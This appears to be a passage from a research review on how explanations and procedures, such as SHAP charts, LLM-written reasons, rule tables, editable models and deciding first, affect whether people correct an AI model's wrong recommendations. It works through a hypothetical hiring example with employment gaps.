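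Explanations can persuade people even when they are not written to do so. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions of either a person's income or whether a school student would pass a class. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by the model in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

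Compared with the prediction alone, the neutral text produced the clearest increase in how much people followed the AI. The effect weakened with the extreme version, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, although the researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as the text became more persuasive. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. In an exploratory comparison, explanations raised agreement with wrong predictions about as much as agreement with right ones, and sometimes more, so people became worse at telling the two apart. This happened even though participants learned the right answer after every case, which recruiters seldom do.

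Marusich and colleagues also had newer models write explanations from the same prompts. The new text was similar enough to the original explanations that the researchers doubt newer models would change the pattern, though they did not test the new text on people.

A similar finding about selecting projects comes only from the trade press. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports an experiment on screening innovations in which narrative explanations could suppress "productive overrides", cases where people correctly reject a flawed recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, apparently about the same experiment, cautions that recommendations without explanations worked better there but are not necessarily better elsewhere. A firm also has to weigh the cost of rejecting a good project against that of backing a bad one.

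### Puzzles and law-school questions

Written reasons do not always hide errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found opposite tendencies in two tasks. The participants were university students, and the AI was right on six of every ten questions.

The first task used visual puzzles in which people pick the missing panel of a pattern. When the AI was wrong, people chose the right answer 16.2% of the time with a written explanation and 37.5% of the time with the AI's probability for each option instead.

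The gap looks large but rests on little data. Each group had 20 people who each saw four wrong answers, so the percentages correspond to 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. A test across all four groups with AI help gave p = .055, just above the usual .05 threshold for significance. The answers also came from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the ones with written reasons, and a smaller network trained on these puzzles supplied the ones with probabilities, so one model's errors may have been easier to spot.

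A smaller study with 27 people measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. Participants solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

The other task used questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and ChatGPT-5 supplied all the AI answers. The table gives results for four groups of 20 people.

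| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers they followed | Wrong answers they corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Reasons written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Reasons written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the AI's written reasons helped people both follow its right answers and correct its wrong ones, and only the group that saw them beat the AI's own 60% accuracy. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrections and for accuracy, so one of them is probably a copying error. Even the best group left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

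Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem better than a visual one. An LSAT reader can also compare each step of the argument with the passage, much as the Siemens workers could compare a heat map with a photograph of a circuit board without defects. Someone reading a verbal account of a visual pattern has to translate it back into shapes before testing it. The studies also differed in their models and in the quality of the reasons, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Neither task gave people information the model lacked or used a model with a planted rule.

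### From written reasons to bars

Like fluent text, a SHAP bar chart can make a wrong mark look as well supported as a right one with the same probability. SHAP scores must add up to the model's output minus its average, so the bars for an 81% mark have the same total whether or not an employer ever dismissed the applicant. Readers can tell the difference only from the labels on the bars, and only if they know how to interpret them.

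Spillner and colleagues' experiment gives the most direct comparison because its text and bar chart presented the same kind of SHAP scores. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer when the AI disagreed with their first choice.

| Format and reader | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
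| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Readers with some experience of AI did better with text than with the chart, which persuaded them at least as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Readers without that experience found the text convincing whether it was right or wrong. So charts, like written reasons, can persuade people even when the AI is wrong.

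The evidence is thin, however. Only 63 people saw the bar chart, each with four wrong suggestions, and the researchers split them by experience afterwards without testing the differences between the groups. They also report that both formats increased switching compared with no explanation, with odds 4.9 times as high for the chart and 6.5 times as high for the text. But the intervals around both figures are very wide, and the group without explanations came from the earlier round, which used scripted suggestions instead of a trained model.

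In the recruiter's example, the chart is not worth having if it persuades her to accept more than about 38% of the marks that are based on the gap. The 59.0% in the table is well above that, but some of those participants would have switched without seeing a chart. They also had only a general impression of a student to weigh against the chart, whereas the recruiter knows a fact that cancels the largest bar in hers.

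A written explanation might help a recruiter use what she knows about a candidate's parental leave. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and others in which people found stories based on SHAP scores more convincing than the scores alone in 93% of cases. The stories also tended to improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, without changing how often they agreed with it. A sentence such as "a fourteen-month gap suggests that an employer dismissed her" states the inference that a bar in a chart of SHAP scores leaves out, so a recruiter who knows about the leave can see which step is false. A recruiter who doesn't know about it might find the same sentence reasonable.

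## Changes to explanations and procedures that help people correct the model

Spelling out the model's inference changes only the wording of an explanation. Researchers have also changed which features a chart emphasises, let people edit the model's rule, asked them for facts the model lacks, and had them commit to an answer before seeing the model's. Any of these changes could help a recruiter tell the model's wrong marks from its right ones, or could just make her override more or fewer marks of both kinds.

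### Highlighting what people lack

A SHAP chart scores each input by how much it changed the model's output, whether or not the reader had already taken that input into account. In *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to score inputs by how much they add to what people already know.

Agent-complementary information value is the gain in average payoff when an ideal user sees the signals V as well as people's own decisions D, rather than D alone. It equals R(D and V) − R(D), where R(V) is the average payoff of an ideal user who sees V. The decisions stand in for everything people know and have used. If the value is small, either the signals carry little information about the truth or people have already used that information.

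A company can also do the reverse and measure what people's decisions add to the model's output. Guo, Wu and colleagues compared decisions in this way using data about deepfake videos. The AI's predictions captured about 65% of the value that all the available information could have provided, while people's unaided judgements captured about 15%. People who had seen the AI's predictions reached only about 30%, so they left much of the information in those predictions unused.

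The 2025 preprint *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* introduces a new explanation called ILIV-SHAP. Like ordinary SHAP, it averages over every order of adding the inputs. But it scores a feature by how much it changes the ideal user's payoff when she sees the model's prediction alongside people's own decisions, rather than by how much it changes the prediction itself.

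An example shows a weakness in this. Suppose a house is worth $4,000 more than average because its age adds $10,000 and its poor finish subtracts $6,000. The model accounts for both effects, but people's own guesses reflect only the age. The ideal user adopts the model's prediction, because the model is always right when it uses both features.

| Features used in the prediction | Predicted difference from average | Squared error (in thousands of dollars, squared) |
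|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 16 |
| Age | +$10,000 | 36 |
| Finish | −$6,000 | 100 |
| Both | +$4,000 | 0 |

Adding the age first increases the squared error by 20, and adding it after the finish reduces the error by 100, so its average contribution is +40. The same calculation gives −24 for the finish. ILIV-SHAP therefore ranks the age first, although people already knew about the age and needed to learn about the finish. The ideal user in the formula sees only the overall prediction, so the scores don't reflect which part of it people already knew. With imperfect models, people's decisions do affect the scores. But if all the quantities follow a joint normal distribution and the payoff depends on squared error, those decisions multiply every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The scores may be better at showing when the prediction adds information than at showing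 which feature people missed.

In the experiment, 421 people in the US each priced twelve houses alone and then priced them again with an AI's help. They saw six facts about each house, but the researchers labeled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled the values so that people could hardly interpret them. One model used all six facts, with noise added. The other used only the four that people could interpret. Both were off by about 14% on average, so they were similarly accurate but differed in what they could add to people's knowledge.

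With the model that used all six facts, people who saw a SHAP table with ILIV-SHAP highlights reduced their average error by 6.94 percentage points. The reduction was 5.88 points with SHAP alone and 5.96 with no explanation, so SHAP alone didn't help. With the other model, people who saw the highlights reduced their error by only 5.31 points. The average across all three displays was 5.96, which implies an average of about 6.3 for the other two. The highlights apparently did some harm when the model had little to add.

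Everyone in the experiment saw the same facts as the better model, which had no planted flawed rule. The outcome was a price, so the experiment has no catch rate. Guo, Wu and colleagues leave cases where people have private information to future work. Highlights could help the recruiter notice a dismissal record she would otherwise miss, which would prevent wrongful overrides. But the company would have to calculate the highlights from recruiters' past unaided decisions, and most of those recruiters would not have made a phone call.

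### Explanations that people can check

A recruiter shown a highlighted bar still has to decide whether the mark is right. Fok and Weld (2022), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation produces complementarity only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. In their example, an AI answers that a path connects the entrance of a maze to its exit, and draws the path. Following a drawn path is quicker than finding one, so a person can accept the correct answers and focus on the rest. For this purpose, the drawing doesn't have to reflect how the AI found the path.

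Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. In eight of them, people with explanations did better than either people or the AI alone. In three of those eight, people also beat both when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. In the other five, people solved a maze or answered questions, and the explanations gave them something to check. Most of the 29 tasks used feature importance scores, which describe how the AI decided but seldom let people check whether the decision is right.

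At best, people can spot a fatal flaw from such scores, as when a lung-cancer classifier highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps. The AI may be wrong for a plausible reason, so people don't notice the flaw. Or it may be right for a bad reason, and a person who rejects the reason may also reject the correct answer. The people who saw gendered words highlighted in biographies had the second problem, and overrode both right and wrong recommendations.

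The phone call removes most of both difficulties for the recruiter. Once she knows about the leave, the gap is no longer a plausible reason to think an employer dismissed the applicant. Few of the marks based on the gap are then right by luck (5% in the invented figures). The chart shows her which claim to check, but she can check it only because she learned about the leave from the call.

Even with the call, she can check only one kind of mark. If the chart shows a dismissal record, her knowledge of the leave doesn't help her judge it, so she accepts the mark and is wrong 10% of the time. A link to the record would let her check whether the name and dates match. If she caught every mistaken record this way, her error rate for returning parents would fall from 6.5% to 3.5%. A link can help here because a dismissal is a past event that someone can look up. No link could show a loan officer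 whether a borrower will repay, and Fok and Weld accept that verification has limited value when the outcome is partly chance.

Some evidence supports making checks easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task. It also cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when given partial solutions than when given no explanation, though complete solutions worked better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 question-answering study by Kim and others, in which people relied less on wrong answers when a language model listed its sources.

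### A second opinion from simple rules

In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo helped people do better than they did on their own and better than the AI, using a form of help less conclusive than a drawn path. The 21 participants, a mix of therapists, other health workers and students, watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rated the quality of the movement. A neural network also rated it, and the screen showed its rating, its confidence and the three features with the largest SHAP scores.

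In one condition, participants also saw a table of three simple rules. Each rule used two cut-offs to turn one measurement of the movement into a rating, and the table flagged contradictions between the rules and the network. Every participant reviewed ten correct and four incorrect outputs in each condition.

| | SHAP | SHAP and rule table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's rating | 67.7% | 67.9% |
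| Accuracy after seeing it | 69.7% | 82.0% |
| Catch rate | 41.6% | 62.1% |
| Wrongful override rate | 11.9% | 4.8% |

The network was right on ten of the fourteen cases (71.4%). People with SHAP alone did slightly worse than the network, and people with the rule table did clearly better. With the table, people overrode the network more often when it was wrong and less often when it was right, which a general increase in distrust could not cause. Among the nine specialist therapists, the wrongful override rate fell from 13.6% to 1.1%.

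The catch rates are based on small numbers, roughly 35 and 52 corrections out of 84 wrong outputs, and Lee and Teo chose the cases. They also fitted the rules to recordings of only 25 people, so the flags might be less useful with a different hospital's patients. Lee and Teo did not plant a flawed rule or give participants any particular fact that the network lacked.

A second opinion helps when its errors differ from the model's. Lee and Teo found that disagreement between the rules and the network identified the network's errors better than the network's own uncertainty did. But if a company built a rule table from its application form, one of the rules would probably concern employment gaps. That rule would agree with the model about returning parents, so the recruiter would see no flag on the marks that her phone call could correct.

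### Correcting the rule once

When the recruiter overrides a mark, she corrects only that one, and the next applicant back from leave gets the same mark. Editing the rule could correct all of these marks, including those of applicants nobody phones, but it could also spread a mistake just as widely. The table uses the two pools of 200 marked applicants from the beginning of this report and assumes that 50 of the wrong marks in each belong to returning parents. It also assumes that if the company adds a field for the reason for a gap, 80% of those parents fill it in and 4% of the dismissed applicants falsely claim parental leave.

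| Correction | Right verdicts when 50 marks are right and 150 wrong | Right verdicts when 150 marks are right and 50 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 150 |
| Separate overrides (40% catch rate, 10% wrongful) | 105 | 155 |
| Edit: ignore gaps | 150 | 50 |
| Edit: excuse gaps that the form attributes to parental leave | 88 | 184 |

Telling the model to ignore gaps has the same effect as overriding every mark, which works well in one pool and very badly in the other. The narrower edit works better than separate overrides only where parents account for most of the errors. It also requires the new field, because the model can't use a fact that isn't in its input.

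Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, built a system that lets people make such edits. It approximates a neural network with a decision tree that matched the network's predictions about 97% of the time. A user can rewrite the tree's rules, and the software converts the edited tree back into a network. On request, it can then adjust the user's cut-offs or rearrange the tree to fit the data better.

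Researchers trained models to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease. They then gave 43 university participants guideline rules drawn from a different part of the data, where the models' own rules were often wrong. One group could only read the model's tree, another could edit it by hand, and the third could also ask the software to improve the edits.

| | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with the software's help |
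|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the data behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Average editing time | | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

The edits made the models more accurate on the cases the guideline described, although the type of explanation had no statistically significant overall effect on that measure. The edits also reduced accuracy on the original data, which is equivalent to a high wrongful override rate. The software's help recovered about half of that loss. Participants who could edit also became much better at predicting the model's answers, partly because they had written some of its rules.

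For the heart-disease task, Chen, Bai and colleagues compared editing the model with correcting it case by case. They retrained the network on cases labelled according to the guideline, and it took 148 labels, or about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds each, to match what people achieved by editing. The comparison favours labelling because a program supplied the labels without mistakes. A recruiter's overrides would contain more mistakes, and they would change the model only if the company used them for retraining.

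Lee and Teo also let participants edit, and measured how well the edits carried over to other patients. Participants changed the cut-offs in the rules, which the software then combined with the unchanged network. Every participant edited under two conditions. In one, they saw a forecast of an edit's effect on performance before committing it, and in the other they also saw a map of how similar patients would shift. When the researchers applied each edit to the patient it was made for, performance rose by 11.5 points with the forecast alone and by 36.4 with both. When they pooled the edits and applied them to all patients, performance rose by 2.4 points with the forecast alone and fell by 5.1 with both.

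A recruiter could easily make the same mistake by generalising from one memorable phone call. She may also hold a flawed rule herself. In a preliminary study by Chen, Bai and colleagues, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, and one remarked that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". The employment counsellors who thought the model was wrong about graduates would presumably have edited it to match that belief. A company could guard against such errors by testing each proposed edit on past applicants with known outcomes, including those the editor did not have in mind.

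### Asking for the missing fact

The recruiter's knowledge can also reach the model as data. One way is to ask people for an adjustment instead of a whole forecast, as *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong show that the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with the random error people make in handling information the algorithm already has, and shrinks with the random error they make in handling their private information. For a perfectly consistent person, the two questions work equally well. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

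A recruiter who weighs job histories erratically would therefore do better if she were asked only for an adjustment. But she may never have had to put a number on parental leave, and she would still need the explanation to choose a good one. She should cut the probability of a dismissal to about 5% if the mark is based on the gap, and leave it near 90% if it is based on a record.

Lage, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Towards Integrating Personal Knowledge into Test-Time Predictions*, propose asking the person whom the prediction concerns for facts instead of numbers. In one of their invented cases, a model rates a transgender man's risk of a heart problem as high when he visits an emergency room, because his haemoglobin is high for a woman, the sex on his record. He takes testosterone, which raises haemoglobin, but neither he nor his doctor knows that this matters. An explanation naming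 haemoglobin would not help him, but asking him about testosterone would let the model revise its estimate.

The software can't ask every applicant every question, so it picks the few that should reduce the model's uncertainty most. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for certainty. Suppose the model gives an applicant an 81% chance of a past dismissal, which is 0.70 bits. Suppose one in ten applicants with such a gap was on parental leave, and only 5% of those on leave had been dismissed. If she says she was on leave, the estimate falls to 5%, and if she says she wasn't, it rises to 89%. Asking about leave would reduce the expected entropy to 0.47 bits, while asking about her hobbies would leave it at 0.70, so the software asks about leave.

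Lage and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, one for identifying a recipe's cuisine from its ingredients and one for identifying birds. They hid some of the features from the model and let the software request up to ten of them per case. Ten answers closed at least half the gap between the model without the hidden features and a model with all of them. Choosing questions separately for each case generally worked better than asking the same questions every time.

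The dataset, rather than people, supplied the answers in these tests. The researchers also trained the model on the hidden features. To do the same, an employer would need past records of why applicants had gaps, and an employer with such records might not have had a flawed rule.

In *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, Li, Lefebvre and colleagues asked online workers which facts an AI should consider when predicting their salary. The 41 people whose responses they kept gave a wide range of answers, some of which, such as communication skills, resembled nothing in existing salary datasets. In a second study, 58 people chose the five health questions they thought most useful for a prediction about them. Their choices clustered around alcohol, nutrition and exercise, whereas the software spread its questions across more topics. Most people felt confident in their own ranking but would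 still have preferred a computer's. The researchers have not yet tested whether people's answers make predictions more accurate.

In hiring, a question on the form would reach the applicants whom the recruiter never phones. But an honest answer could hurt them if the model gives lower ratings to CVs with a parental-leave gap, as ChatGPT did in the 2023 tests by Frermann and colleagues. Some applicants might also lie. In another of Lage and colleagues' stories, a family is flagged to child protection because of a child's outbursts, and the family can document the diagnosis that explains them. An employer could likewise ask for proof of leave, though that would add a burden for the people the question is meant to help.

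Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose using human judgement to distinguish cases that look the same to the algorithm, without requiring anyone to name the missing fact. For example, a screening model must give the same score to two applicants with identical dates, jobs and degrees. If recruiters judge such applicants differently and tend to be right, the company has evidence that recruiters know something the form omits, and can use their verdicts for those cases.

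### Deciding before seeing the mark

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an answer. It changes the procedure, whereas the remedies described so far change the model or the explanation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI, the most common form is to make people record their own answer before they see the model's.

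*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that forcing of this kind reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did. People tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In it, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

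If the recruiter recorded her verdict first, she would recall the phone call before the mark could distract her. She would write "not dismissed", and seeing a different answer from the model would give her a reason to open the chart. Spillner and colleagues found that people look longer at advice that contradicts them.

But if she sticks to her first answer, she overrides every mark on a returning parent, including the correct ones, and is wrong 30.5% of the time. To avoid that, she also has to read an explanation and let it change her mind. Deciding first doesn't guarantee that people keep using what they know, either. The hiring managers who relied less on their private rating after reading the AI's reasoning had all recorded a decision before they read it.

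### Arguments for and against each answer

Another procedure removes the recommendation. Evaluative AI, which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, gives evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the person. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an ordinary explanation. The study's 450 participants reported illegal posts on an imitation social network and had to choose the provision of German law that each post broke.

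A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short rationale. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. Each person with AI help handled one post where the AI was right and one where it favoured a wrong provision.

| | One recommendation with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
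| Right provision chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The loss when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the study also did not show that the two displays worked equally well. If the measured differences are accurate, the arguments lead to more right answers overall once the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven. With a model that is 90% accurate, people would do better with a single recommendation. For the returning parents in the recruiter's example, whose marks are wrong 69.5% of the time, the arguments would work much better.

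The arguments helped most when the AI's suggestion was close to the right provision and least when it was legally irrelevant, since people often rejected irrelevant suggestions anyway. "Dismissed" is a similarly plausible mistake for a person with a long gap.

The experiment can't show whether the arguments themselves mattered. The display with arguments also had no highlighted answer, so the gain may have come from leaving the choice open. The arguments for the wrong provision were also stronger than the others. People's written reasons for their reports were no better than those of people without AI help. No participant had private information, and the researchers inserted the errors one by one instead of building a flawed rule into the model.

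An evaluative display for the recruiter might list the fourteen-month gap and the two short jobs as evidence for a dismissal, alongside other explanations of a gap, such as study, illness or parental leave. Seeing "parental leave" could remind her of the phone call when she needs it. In Chan's experiment, knowing a benign reason made people value an explanation more only if someone had walked them through the connection. A list of alternatives would supply part of that connection. Nobody has tested such a display with a real private fact.

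Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found another reason to leave the recommendation out. In an experiment with 290 people, participants performed equally well whether the design recommended an answer or presented hypotheses. But those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to reach a judgement, which changed the kinds of errors they made. Experts were as susceptible to this effect as novices.

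For the recruiter, that shift could mean leaving more innocent people marked. In the pool with 150 right marks and 50 wrong ones, one recruiter might override 20 of the wrong marks and 15 of the right ones. Another, who needs less evidence to believe someone was dismissed, might override 10 of the wrong marks and 5 of the right ones. Both would end with 155 right verdicts out of 200, but the first would leave 30 people wrongly marked as dismissed and the second 40.
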